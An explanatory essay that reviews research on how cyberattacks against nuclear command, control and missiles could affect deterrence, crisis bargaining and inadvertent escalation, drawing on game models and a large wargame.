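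Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, cite Canopy Wing as a capability worth hiding, because the Soviet Union could apparently have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. They add that the Soviets may have done so for their strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. Perimeter entered service at about the same time, but Soviet engineers had begun work on it in the 1970s, so Canopy Wing cannot have been the original reason for building Perimeter.

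American officials had found similar weaknesses in their own system. Gartzke and Lindsay cite a declassified history in which a military task group reported in 1979 that the warning and communications systems were "fragile". A broader study two years later found that the United States could not be sure its leaders would survive a surprise attack and stay in contact with their forces. The Soviet Union never tried to exploit these weaknesses. It may not have known how serious they were, and it had good reason to doubt that every American submarine would hold its fire.

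### Sabotage before launch

The United States has also looked for ways to make enemy missiles fail before they take off, an approach the Pentagon calls "left of launch". Futter explains that officials wanted it to supplement interceptors, which try to hit missiles in flight. The officials had accepted that there would never be enough interceptors, or money to build them, to deal with every missile threat. In April 2016 Brian McKeon, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that such tools would reduce the burden on existing defences.

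North Korea is the only country where the United States is widely reported to have used cyberattacks against nuclear-capable missiles. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the North Korean missile programme in 2014. These attacks were suspected of causing failures of the Musudan, a missile that could in theory reach Guam. North Korea tested it eight times in 2016, and only one flight clearly succeeded. But according to CSIS's article, there is no concrete evidence that American cyberattacks caused any failures.

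Poor engineering would explain the Musudan's record about as well. North Korea had adapted it from an old Soviet submarine missile, and sometimes tested it again within weeks of a failure, which left little time to find out what had gone wrong. If a missile at that stage of development has a 70% chance of failing on each flight, the chance of seven or more failures in eight tests is about one in four, even without sabotage. In 2017 North Korea switched to missiles with a different engine, and after a few more failures it successfully tested missiles of intercontinental range in July and November. If hackers did sabotage the Musudan, they didn't delay the programme for long.

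Missile tests are the closest an attacker can get to a rehearsal, but saboteurs can't tell a failure they caused from one that would have happened anyway unless they can read the enemy's own investigation. Tests are also easier to sabotage than wartime launches. Engineers test one missile at a time, often a new design, and satellites may have watched them prepare for days. In a war, North Korea could fire several proven types from hidden positions. Each act of sabotage could also reveal the weakness it relied on, and Green and Long observe that North Korea could then fix it.

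Futter's main objection is that such programmes alarm countries they are not aimed at. An interceptor is useful only after a missile is launched, but sabotage would probably have to happen before launch and depend on earlier intrusions, so it is hard to present as purely defensive. Russia and China can also count American interceptors and see that there are too few to stop a large attack, but they cannot count exploits, and the United States has no convincing way to show which ones it lacks. Futter thinks it highly unlikely that the United States could or would want to use hacking to prepare a disarming first strike, but he expects Russia and China to fear it anyway.

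Futter thought that Russia might respond by keeping its forces on high alert, and that China might build more weapons and reconsider its promise never to use them first. China's arsenal has since grown, from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024 by the Pentagon's estimates. But Futter acknowledges that Chinese planners also worry about American interceptors and precise conventional missiles, so it is hard to say how much fear of cyberattacks contributed to the buildup. China's official policy is still never to use nuclear weapons first.

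Russia and China would probably assume that American hackers were trying to get into their missile systems whatever Washington said about North Korea, as supporters of sabotage could point out. But public plans for sabotage make that fear easier to justify and encourage other countries to develop the same methods. Futter would prefer the nuclear powers to discuss limits on cyberattacks against each other's weapons.

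### Adding cyberattacks to missiles

Cyberattacks are more useful alongside other weapons, because they don't have to destroy the target themselves. Lindsay gives the example of Israel, which reportedly used them to disable Syrian air defences when its aircraft bombed a nuclear facility in 2007. The defences had to fail only during the raid.

A nuclear attacker might similarly use hacking to delay the enemy's launch order until its own missiles arrived, or to make some of the surviving weapons fail. Suppose a missile strike destroys nine in ten of the enemy's weapons. Each survivor has a 90% chance of working, and the attacker's interceptors stop 80% of those fired. Each weapon in the original arsenal therefore has a 1.8% chance of getting through. If sabotage makes half of the survivors fail, that chance falls to 0.9%. The table shows the chance that no weapon gets through.

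| Size of arsenal | Missile strike and interceptors | The same, plus sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 weapons | 70% | 83% |
| 100 weapons | 16% | 40% |
| 1,000 weapons | practically zero | 0.01% |

Without the missile strike and interceptors, sabotage that disabled each weapon with probability 0.5 would have about a one in a million chance of stopping all 20. Combined with them, it makes a noticeable difference, especially against 100 weapons. But even in the most favourable case, there is a 17% chance that a nuclear weapon gets through, and no leader is likely to feel safe with that. The example also favours the attacker by assuming that interceptors work equally well against any number of missiles. A strike on 1,000 weapons would leave about 90 for them to stop, compared with about two from an arsenal of 20.

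Cimbala (2022), in *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War*, argues that the Cold War arsenals were so large that fairly simple warning and command systems were good enough. The superpowers built so many weapons partly because they didn't fully trust some of them to work. Cimbala warns that smaller forces might be less able to withstand a missile attack combined with a cyberattack. This is a reasonable concern about the cuts since the Cold War, but it applies much more to the smaller nuclear powers, because the United States and Russia each still have well over a thousand warheads ready for use.

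The number of warheads can be a misleading guide to how well an arsenal would survive a cyberattack. Britain normally has one missile submarine on patrol at a time, and a flaw in that submarine's launch system could disable every warhead on board. The American arsenal is divided among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, so it is safer than the same number of warheads would be on a few submarines. A state that fears a disarming attack therefore gains more from having different kinds of weapons than from putting extra warheads on the ones it has.

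The defending state can also build more weapons of all kinds. If it has 60 weapons instead of 20, the attacker's chance of stopping them all in the last example falls from 83% to 58%, lower than its chance against 20 weapons without hacking. According to CSIS's article, some states are likely to react to the threat of cyberattack in this way, and rivals may see the new weapons as aggressive and build more of their own.

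## Does a secret ability to disable an enemy's weapons make war more likely?

A state with a hidden way to disable some of its enemy's nuclear weapons has reason to take a harder line in a crisis, but it can't tell the enemy why without losing the advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this makes war more likely. They think an attack the victim doesn't notice is more dangerous than one it does, because the victim goes on making threats with weapons that may not work. Most earlier writers worried about attacks the victim notices, because it might fire its weapons before losing them. A cyberattack alone would almost certainly fail to disarm a nuclear power, but Gartzke and Lindsay's argument requires only that a government believes its exploit gives it an edge.

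### Why an exploit is hard to bargain with

Unlike most weapons and plans, nuclear weapons keep their value when the enemy learns about them. An enemy that knows all about a state's missiles still has little chance of stopping every one, and a single missile could destroy the enemy's capital. Soviet leaders could therefore parade missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let American satellites photograph their missile and submarine bases. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness helped keep the peace during the Cold War, because each side could estimate how destructive a war would be and knew that the other could too. They admit that the openness was never complete, since both sides hid their submarines and prepared to attack each other's command systems.

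Exploits lose their value quickly once discovered. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A state that describes an exploit in enough detail to make its threat believable also tells the enemy what to repair, but a vague threat is hard to distinguish from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, and conclude that cyberattacks are better used than threatened, while the opposite is true of nuclear weapons. They compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor, when a warning might have made Washington take Japan more seriously but would also have led the Americans to move their fleet.

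A reputation for skilful hacking may still discourage enemies in general. A state could also reveal an exploit that would take the enemy a long time to remove, such as a device planted deep inside its hardware, and demand concessions in the meantime. But the enemy could withdraw those concessions once it had removed the exploit.

### A crisis with no possible deal

Suppose that states A and B both claim a territory worth 100 to each of them, and that each would suffer losses of 10 in a war. B thinks the odds are even. It expects a war to bring it 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, so it would give up as much as 60 to avoid one. A has a secret exploit against B's command system, so it puts its chance of winning at 90%. It expects a war to bring it 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, so it demands at least 80. B's best offer falls 20 short, even though both governments are acting reasonably given what they know.

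In general, a deal is possible only if

(A's estimate of its chances − B's estimate of A's chances) × stake ≤ combined cost of war

Here the left side is 0.4 × 100 = 40 and the right side is 20. The table shows how the outcome depends on what B knows and what it can repair.

| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has no exploit | 40 | 60 | 40 to 60 |
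| A has an exploit and B doesn't know | 80 | 60 | None |
| B knows about the exploit but can't fix the flaw | 80 | 100 | 80 to 100 |
| A reveals the exploit and B fixes the flaw | 40 | 60 | 40 to 60 |

A could get a deal worth at most 60 by revealing its exploit, but it expects 80 from a war. It may want to fight even if it isn't sure the exploit will work. If the exploit has a 70% chance of working, and A has an even chance of winning when it fails, A's overall chance of winning is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 78%. It then expects 68 from a war, still more than B will offer. A prefers war to B's best offer as long as it thinks the exploit is more likely to work than to fail.

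A vague claim would help only if B thought it was at least 50% likely to be true, in which case B would raise its offer to 80. But if vague claims worked, states without exploits would make them too, and B would have less reason to believe them.

The example works only if war does fairly little damage. If war did 50 worth of damage to each side, A would settle for 40 and B would give up the whole territory, so they could make a deal despite disagreeing about the odds. Nuclear war would do far more damage than that. The example therefore best fits a conventional war in which A hopes its exploit will keep B's nuclear weapons out of the fighting. When both sides expect a nuclear war, both would rather give way than fight, and the danger is that each waits for the other to give way first.

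### The game of chicken

Game theorists often model a nuclear crisis as chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, a report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, adds a cyber capability for stopping missiles before launch. One or both players may have it, which creates uncertainty. The report presents this model as a first step towards fuller ones. *A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game* (Soper, 2019) also starts from chicken, and works out how players would behave in two cases, one where each knows the other's cyber capabilities and one where each has to guess.

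A game with invented payoffs can illustrate how hidden sabotage affects a crisis between two nuclear states. If one state stands firm and the other backs down, the first gains 10 and the second loses 10. If both back down, neither gains or loses. If both stand firm, there is a nuclear war and each loses 100. When neither state can sabotage the other, there is an equilibrium in which each stands firm in one crisis out of ten. Standing firm then has an average payoff of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and backing down also averages 0.1 × −10 = −1, so neither state gains by changing its behaviour. Both stand firm, and war breaks out, in one crisis out of a hundred.

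Now suppose sabotage would cut a state's losses in a war from 100 to 5. A state with this ability would rather fight than back down, so it always stands firm.

| Who can sabotage the other's weapons | What happens | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Each stands firm one time in ten | 1% |
| Only A, and B knows | A stands firm and B backs down | 0% |
| Only A, and B has no idea | A stands firm and B still stands firm one time in ten | 10% |
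| Both | Both stand firm | 100% |

Soper found a similar pattern. Conflict was more likely when both sides had advanced cyber capabilities, whatever they knew about each other. If only one side had them and both knew it, the crisis was more stable, because the stronger side could stand firm. If the players had to guess each other's capabilities, a one-sided advantage could make the crisis more or less stable, depending on what each had believed beforehand. In the invented example, B backs down once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that A can sabotage its weapons. That prevents a war even if B's suspicion is wrong, although B loses the dispute.

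The most alarming results in the table require sabotage to prevent 95% of the damage from a nuclear war, which is almost certainly unachievable against a large arsenal. If both sides could only halve their losses, to 50 each, each would stand firm one time in five, and the chance of war would rise from 1% to 4%. This effect is smaller but still worrying. The larger effects would require a leader who greatly overestimated what the exploit could do.

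### What the target finds out

Gartzke and Lindsay also consider what happens when the target discovers an intrusion or wrongly thinks it has. The table lists the outcomes they expect in a crisis.

| What the target believes | The intrusion is real | There is no intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | War becomes more likely | Deterrence holds |
| Someone has broken in, and it can't undo the damage | The attacker can demand concessions, or the target may use its weapons before it loses them | The enemy can bluff its way to concessions, or the target may use its weapons before it loses them |
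| Someone has broken in, and it has repaired the damage | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

The middle row has two very different outcomes because Gartzke and Lindsay don't claim to know how frightened leaders behave. A government that learns its weapons may not work has a reason to compromise, because it is weaker than it thought. But it may also conclude that an attack is coming and fire whatever it has left. The risk is greatest if it finds only part of the intrusion and doesn't realise that it has already lost the weapons it hopes to use.

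Canopy Wing, the American plan to disrupt Soviet command links, is the closest thing to a real case. *Digital Strangelove* (Lindsay, 2020) says the Soviets changed their communications procedures after learning of it, though Green and Long are less certain. If they did, the case belongs in the bottom row. No war followed, but this was a single discovery outside an acute crisis, so it is weak evidence of what a government would do if it discovered such a plan while an enemy was mobilising.

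### Which pairs of states are most at risk

Gartzke and Lindsay see the greatest danger in rivalries like that between the United States and North Korea, where the weaker side is willing to go to the brink of war. Because North Korea's arsenal is small, the United States has more hope of limiting the damage through sabotage, and so more reason to prepare it. North Korea is also less likely to notice the sabotage. If it then threatened war in the belief that its missiles worked, American leaders would have less reason to back down than it expected. Preparations meant to protect Americans in a war would have made war more likely. Gartzke and Lindsay wrote this before North Korea's intercontinental missile tests, so both sides would now have more at stake.

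China would be more likely than North Korea to notice an American intrusion. In a crisis between China and the United States, Gartzke and Lindsay therefore worry more about coercion, hasty use of nuclear weapons or growing hostility than about China failing to notice an intrusion. China's growing arsenal should also make American leaders less confident that sabotage would protect them.

They consider the United States and Russia more stable, because each has a large arsenal and defends its networks well enough to make an intrusion risky. Because of Canopy Wing, though, they doubt that this risk has kept either side out of the other's networks. India and Pakistan are evenly matched. Each may be tempted by the other's weaknesses but lack the skill to exploit them. Their crises are dangerous anyway, because leaders would have little time to decide and Pakistan is willing to use nuclear weapons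 first. These are judgements about broad types of rivalry, because reliable data on any of these countries' cyber operations against nuclear systems are secret.

A hidden exploit could also mislead allies. A country that relies on another's nuclear weapons for protection might provoke an enemy that has secretly disabled them. If the protector has the exploit, an ally that doesn't know about it may see the protector's boldness as reckless and start looking for other ways to defend itself.

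### When states reveal their secrets

Governments sometimes reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, studied this choice in long peacetime rivalries and found that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when the enemy may be unable to counter it. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, explains that this corrects an older focus on crises and wars, when governments have the most reason to keep secrets. In peacetime, a display of strength can also win allies and discourage rivals over many years.

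In an earlier article, Green and Long contrast an American decision to hide an intelligence capability with a decision to reveal one. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability. In 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet air defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying about it. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to change their habits.

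An exploit against nuclear command and control is a poor candidate for disclosure by this standard. It would be hard to replace, and once the enemy knew about the flaw, it could probably fix it easily. Stealth aircraft are much easier to reveal, because they remain hard to see on radar even when the enemy knows about them. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes the F-117 and B-2 among its cases of capabilities that the United States revealed deliberately.

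The United States also tried revealing what stealth aircraft could do while spreading false information about how they worked. Holmes recommends this approach more generally, and Green and Long cite a 1988 CIA assessment that found no Soviet system to counter stealth. The approach would be harder to use with an exploit. Suppose A proved its ability by switching off one of B's radars for an hour without explaining how. B would search that radar and everything connected to it, and A couldn't be sure that its other exploits would survive the search. In a crisis, B might also mistake the failure for the start of an attack.

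Secrecy can also mislead the state that has the exploit. Holmes warns that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may perform badly or not work at all. Green and Long add that very few American officials know about all of their country's secret programmes. Even in classified wargames, organisers may ask players to trust that a capability exists and will work, which one participant called "magic pixie dust". Such secrecy weakens the simple bargaining model, because A's diplomats may not know about the exploit and so may not raise their demands. But it makes overconfidence worse, because the few leaders who do know may have nobody around them who can question it.

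Lindsay still thinks it may be reasonable to prepare such cyberattacks to limit the damage if a nuclear war begins. He asks leaders to weigh that benefit consciously against the added risk that deterrence will fail. The two are hard to compare because the benefit would come only in a war, while the risk exists in every serious crisis.

### A wargame with four kinds of team

How much this matters depends on how leaders react to uncertainty. Schneider complains that scholars have simply assumed contradictory answers. Some expect a government that doubts its command system to strike first, while others expect it to be more careful. A third group worries more about overconfident leaders. Schneider and colleagues designed their wargame to compare these views.

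The 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six. They played online and in eleven places, including American universities, a nuclear weapons laboratory, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71% were American, and 56% were professionals with at least 15 years of experience. Each team played the cabinet of an invented country, with a head of state, a defence minister and other advisers.

The teams' country, Our State, had the same military strength as its neighbour, Other State, and both had nuclear weapons on several kinds of launcher. In the first crisis, Other State stirred up an uprising in a disputed border region, declared the region its own and hinted at using nuclear weapons to keep it. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using nuclear weapons first. In each crisis the teams wrote a plan and chose from a list of 16 actions.

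Schneider and colleagues varied only whether a team had an exploit that would probably cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and whether its intelligence services told it that Other State had the same kind of exploit against it. This created four groups, in which teams had both an exploit and a vulnerability, only the exploit, only the vulnerability, or neither. The cards describing the exploit and the vulnerability were worded almost identically, and both said that the attack would work for an unknown length of time and that investigators might eventually trace it.

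| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used a cyberattack on nuclear command, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Just over 30% of teams without an exploit | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Just over 30% of teams without an exploit | 0% |

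No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. Only nine teams (9%) did in the second, and all nine had an exploit. With so few launches, the difference between 21% and 11% comes down to two or three teams. The difference between teams with and without an exploit is more convincing. About half of all teams had an exploit, and if exploits had made no difference, the chance that all nine would come from that half is roughly one in 500.

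Teams with an exploit were also bolder in other ways. Almost 90% of them put their nuclear forces on alert in the second crisis, while teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so. In the written plans for that crisis, 43 teams described attacks on Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to rely on the cyberattack, 19 to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes or special forces raids, and four to use other attacks without it. One team with an exploit proposed to hack the command system, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional strikes, retake the lost territory and force a surrender.

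Schneider and colleagues take this as support for Gartzke and Lindsay's idea that a short-lived exploit encourages a state to attack in other ways while the exploit still works. The counts of written plans are weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because a team that had already decided to attack nuclear weapons would use every tool it had.

Many players chose the cyberattack because they thought it less likely to escalate the war than an air strike. They saw it as covert and possibly deniable, and some planned it alongside secret raids. But Other State might not see it that way. In the middle of a war, it would lose the ability to launch its nuclear weapons, and it would have little reason to believe its enemy's denial.

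### How teams dealt with their own vulnerability

Fear of the enemy's exploit did not lead teams to strike first, and no team's plan cited fear of a cyberattack as the reason for using nuclear weapons. Among players whose teams had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60% said the vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons in the first crisis, and 48% said so in the second. Some doubted that their own weapons would fire.

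These teams knew about an intrusion and couldn't fix it, which puts them in the middle row of Gartzke and Lindsay's table. Fear of losing its weapons didn't lead any team to fire first. This supports the idea that a known weakness encourages nuclear restraint, at least among people who have a few hours to think and face no real danger. The game gives less support to the idea that a known weakness encourages compromise, because most teams still ordered air strikes in the second crisis.

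But vulnerability created a less obvious danger. Some teams let lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate launches, so that an attack on the command system couldn't prevent a launch. One team with both cards ordered commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State about the order. The team hoped to discourage a cyberattack, but a computer fault that looked like one could have started a nuclear war. Another team proposed announcing that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

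Schneider and colleagues found this evidence mainly in teams' written plans and survey responses. It shows that people under this kind of pressure think of giving up control, but not how often a real government would do so.

Each side's precautions could also make the other side's position worse. A team with both an exploit and a vulnerability was about half as likely to use its exploit in the first crisis as a team with only an exploit, so fear of retaliation in kind held some players back. In the second crisis that restraint disappeared. Some players said they attacked because they assumed their own system was compromised and wanted to delay a nuclear strike.

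### How well players stand in for leaders

Schneider and colleagues see wargames as a way to study decisions for which almost no evidence exists. No government has fought a nuclear war after a cyberattack on its command system, and any records of such operations would be secret. A survey can pose the same question but gives people little time to become absorbed in it. When the researchers gave the same scenario to online wargame players and survey respondents, 97.5% of the players answered questions about its facts correctly, compared with 73% of the respondents. Cabinets also decide as groups, which a survey of individuals can't reproduce. In one wargame team, a player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive".

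The players still didn't have to live with a failed attack, answer to voters or order the deaths of real people. A leader who did might be more cautious or might panic. The teams also had only one turn in each crisis and no live opponent. Many plans said what the team would do if Other State reacted in a certain way, and some players said they were saving the exploit for later. This somewhat reassured the researchers, but planning for a reaction is easier than facing one.

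The players also came from varied backgrounds. About 15% described themselves as cyber experts and 16% as nuclear experts. Experts in both fields used the exploit, as did students and members of the public, so inexperience alone does not explain the enthusiasm for it. It is unclear whether heads of government would share that enthusiasm.

The finding of overconfidence needs the most care, because players who trusted a card that said "high probability of success" were not necessarily overconfident. The cards gave them a powerful exploit, which Schneider and colleagues admit would be unlikely to exist unless the enemy had a highly centralised command system with very few backups. The researchers exaggerated its power on purpose, so that if it had no effect, they could rule out an effect from a weaker one. It did have an effect, so the game can't show how leaders would behave with the unreliable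 exploits they are more likely to have.

Two other results are better evidence of players' faith in hacking. Players trusted their own exploit more than they feared the enemy's, although the cards described them in almost the same words. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit included one in their plan for the second crisis, with no information about whether it would work, and some made it central to their strategy. These players already had this faith before the game, and officials who hear about a secret capability from its enthusiasts might too.

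The game tested only half of Gartzke and Lindsay's argument. It showed that a state with an exploit may become bolder, but not what happens when that state confronts an enemy that suspects nothing and refuses to back down. Testing that would take a game in which two live teams negotiate after one has secretly compromised the other's weapons.

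## How could a cyber intrusion set off a nuclear war nobody wanted?

A cyber intrusion may convince a country that its enemy plans to disable its nuclear weapons, even if the enemy has no such plan. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment describes three new ways hacking could do this. The country may mistake spying for an attack, malicious code may spread by accident from ordinary military systems to nuclear ones, or the country may find an intruder and blame the wrong government. The hackers may think they are doing something fairly harmless, so their government may see no reason to stop them.

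Acton thinks a government that mistakenly feared losing its nuclear weapons would be more likely to fire a few, to frighten the other side into backing down, than to try to disarm it. It might only make threats or move its mobile missiles out of their bases, but that would still make nuclear use more likely later. The United States is more confident of keeping its weapons, but if it thought Russia was attacking its early-warning system, it might conclude that a nuclear strike was about to follow. Acton calls this mistake "misinterpreted warning".

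### Spying that looks like preparation

Suppose American and Chinese warships collide near Taiwan and both countries mobilise. American intelligence officers want to know whether China is readying its nuclear weapons, so they break into a network that tracks its mobile missile launchers. They only want early warning, but Chinese technicians find the intrusion two days later.

Chinese leaders would have two reasons to be afraid. Even if the Americans were only collecting data, they could use it to guide missiles to the launchers. Chinese leaders also couldn't be certain that the Americans were only collecting data, because working out what a piece of code can do takes time. Even if the code could only copy files, the hackers could use the same weakness to bring in something destructive until technicians repaired it. Satellite spying is less alarming in this respect, because a state rarely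 learns whether its camouflage has hidden its launchers, but it knows its network defences have failed when it finds an intruder.

If Beijing then sent more launchers out of their bases, American satellites would see them leave, and the spying would have caused the kind of activity it was meant to detect.

Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. Ben Buchanan's 2016 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies the idea to hacking. States break into each other's networks partly to defend themselves, for example to learn what the other side's hackers are planning, but the victim cannot see that the purpose is defensive.

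*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham, examines how this might happen between the United States and China. Serious cyberattacks take so long to prepare that a state that wants the option of using them in a war has to break into its rival's networks during peacetime. In 2010 the Pentagon defined such preparation to include identifying how a system is configured and securing future access to it. Spies do both of these things too. There is some evidence that the hackers who caused the 2015 blackout in Ukraine first broke in to spy.

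A crisis makes misreading more likely because defenders search their networks harder and may mistake a years-old intrusion for a response to the crisis. The intruder has little reason to explain what it was doing and no good way to prove it.

Buchanan and Cunningham looked for signs that the American and Chinese governments understood this danger. American policymakers recognised that others could mistake spying for preparing an attack, although recent changes in strategy might have increased the risk. Chinese writers recognised that a cyberattack was hard to tell from preparations for one, but didn't discuss how the confusion could cause escalation. The countries had no crisis hotline for cyberspace. Buchanan and Cunningham concluded that the risk "cannot be dismissed", but admitted that their evidence could also support the opposite view. Much of that evidence concerned doctrine and organisation,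 which are weak guides to what frightened leaders would do.

### Code that spreads too far

A government's hackers could get into a nuclear system by accident, even if they had orders to stay out. Suppose the collision near Taiwan has led to a conventional war, and American hackers attack the computers that run Chinese air defences. Their code spreads through a shared maintenance system to a missile brigade with nuclear warheads, and the brigade's screens go blank. Chinese leaders would see a nuclear unit fail during a war with the country most able to cause the failure. The Americans might not know that their code had reached the brigade.

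Distance limits a bomb's accidental damage, and planners can estimate the chance of hitting the building next door. To make the same estimate for malicious code, they need to know how the enemy's networks connect, which is harder to find out. NotPetya showed how far code can spread beyond its target, though its makers took much less care than Stuxnet's.

Isolating nuclear networks would help, but nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. Acton noted in 2020 that every nuclear-armed state except Britain had aircraft or missiles that could carry nuclear or conventional weapons. Each of these aircraft and missiles is a possible link between nuclear and conventional networks.

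### The wrong culprit and the true denial

Suppose that, during the same crisis, American technicians find dormant code in the early-warning network. North Korea put it there two years earlier for its own purposes. Washington suspects China because the two countries are about to fight. This time, Beijing is telling the truth when it says it knows nothing about the code.

American officials have heard such denials before, including over Volt Typhoon, the hackers found inside American water and power companies. Suppose they think there is a 70% chance that China planted the code. An innocent China would certainly deny it. If a guilty China would certainly deny it too, the denial is worthless as evidence, and the probability stays at 70%. If China usually admitted half of its operations, the denial would mean something:

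(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1) ≈ 54%

A state that always denies its operations, or refuses on principle to comment on them, therefore loses a way to clear itself when it is innocent. China could try to prove its innocence by identifying the real culprit, but that might reveal its own access to North Korean networks, and Washington might suspect a forgery. North Korea would have little reason to admit responsibility.

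The United States has misidentified the source of a cyber intrusion before. In February 1998, while preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that hackers had broken into its military networks. According to Richard Clarke, then at the White House, officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. The mistake was not very dangerous, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the United States was already close to attacking it.

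Investigators usually get better answers when they have more time, but leaders in a crisis may not be able to wait. American officials took about two weeks to blame Russia for the false-flag cyberattack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, while the entire Cuban missile crisis lasted thirteen days. Acton acknowledges that a government might be more cautious if it knows its evidence is thin. But if it believes the intrusion begins a large attack on its nuclear forces, it may see caution as the riskier choice.

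Another country could also cause the confusion on purpose, though Acton thinks an accident is much more plausible now. Some American strategists in the Cold War worried that China would fire a nuclear missile at one superpower, hoping it would blame the other. Acton calls this fear absurd because a nuclear war between the superpowers would have been a disaster for China too. But deliberate deception is fairly common in peacetime. Russian hackers reportedly took over an Iranian group's tools and used them against targets in at least 35 countries, and some victims may have blamed Iran at first.

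### A fault with no hacker behind it

A government may also believe it is under cyberattack when nobody has touched its systems. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an attack has begun. If it fears a missile attack and its sensors would detect 99% of them, detecting nothing lowers the probability to about 0.1%. If it fears a cyberattack and its staff would notice only one in five, detecting nothing lowers the probability only to about 8%. In principle, a state that thinks its enemy's hackers are highly skilled could convince itself that it was under attack without finding any evidence.

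Officers could mistake an ordinary fault for a cyberattack. In 2010, a loose circuit card cut off contact with fifty American missiles. It happened in peacetime and the Air Force found the cause, but during a war with Russia, officers might have suspected hackers first. Acton adds that operators have a selfish reason to blame an attacker if their superiors would otherwise blame them. People can also mistake a cyberattack for something else, as the managers of the Polish heating plant did when they accused a contractor of sabotage, but they were not expecting an attack.

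### Satellites and command networks with two jobs

Entanglement adds to the danger because it gives an enemy sound military reasons to attack systems that also serve nuclear forces. Acton (2018) observed in *Escalation Through Entanglement* that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly threaten shared systems in space or far from the likely battlefields. Cyber weapons extend this reach.

Suppose China is firing conventional missiles at American bases in a war over Taiwan. American early-warning satellites detect the launches and pass the data to missile defences. To help more missiles get through, Chinese hackers disable a ground station that receives the data. The United States also relies on those satellites for its first warning of a nuclear attack, so officials in Washington would have to decide whether China had blinded them to win a battle or to hide a nuclear launch. The 2018 US nuclear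 policy review explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on warning and command systems. That threat might deter such an attack, but if one happened anyway, Washington would be under pressure to carry it out.

The United States could cause the same alarm in Beijing. China may use one command network for both its conventional and its nuclear missiles. If so, American hackers who disrupted it to protect ships from conventional missiles would also cut off nuclear units. Chinese leaders could reasonably wonder whether the nuclear units had been the real target.

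Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, calls these "incidental attacks" and expects new weapons to create more reasons for them. Long-range gliders, for example, fly too low for most warning radars to detect, and early-warning satellites are probably the best way to spot their launch. If the United States used conventional gliders against China, it would have a new reason to disable Chinese satellites that had previously mattered only for nuclear warning.

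The danger also depends on how quickly a state plans to retaliate. A state that intends to absorb a nuclear attack before responding can tolerate losing a satellite, but if a state intends to fire before the enemy's missiles land, losing one may make its leaders feel they have to decide while they can still see an attack coming. In 2019 Acton thought China was considering a move towards launching under attack, at least during a crisis, and the Pentagon has since reported that China is working towards such a posture.

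### What American and Chinese researchers agreed on

Few studies on this subject have had authors from both China and the United States. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) brought together experts from Carnegie and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, a Chinese think tank, and identified four types of situation that deserved particular attention.

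| What happens | A likely purpose | What the target may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Spying inside the core of the nuclear command system | Warning of a nuclear launch | An attack on its nuclear forces is coming |
| Spying in a system that supports or shares nuclear command | Ordinary military intelligence, perhaps without knowledge of the nuclear link | The same, with less certainty |
| A cyberattack on a shared or supporting system | An advantage in a conventional war | The attack is aimed at its nuclear forces |
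| A fault or human error at a time of deep suspicion | None | Hackers caused it, or missiles are on their way |

Nuclear forces rely on ordinary systems such as the electricity supply. Hackers who attack a power company may not know that a nuclear command post depends on it, because governments keep such links secret. Secrecy also causes trouble inside governments. The people who run cyber operations and the people who run nuclear forces usually work in separate organisations that seldom talk to each other. A senior official may therefore approve an intrusion without hearing from anyone who understands how it would look to the other side.

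Perkovich and colleagues identify three features of the relationship that make misunderstandings more likely. The two countries organise their nuclear forces and command systems very differently, so each may struggle to understand what it has found in the other's networks. Both are building systems that mix nuclear and conventional missions, including a planned American network to link sensors and communications across all the armed services. They also disagree about who is stronger in cyberspace.

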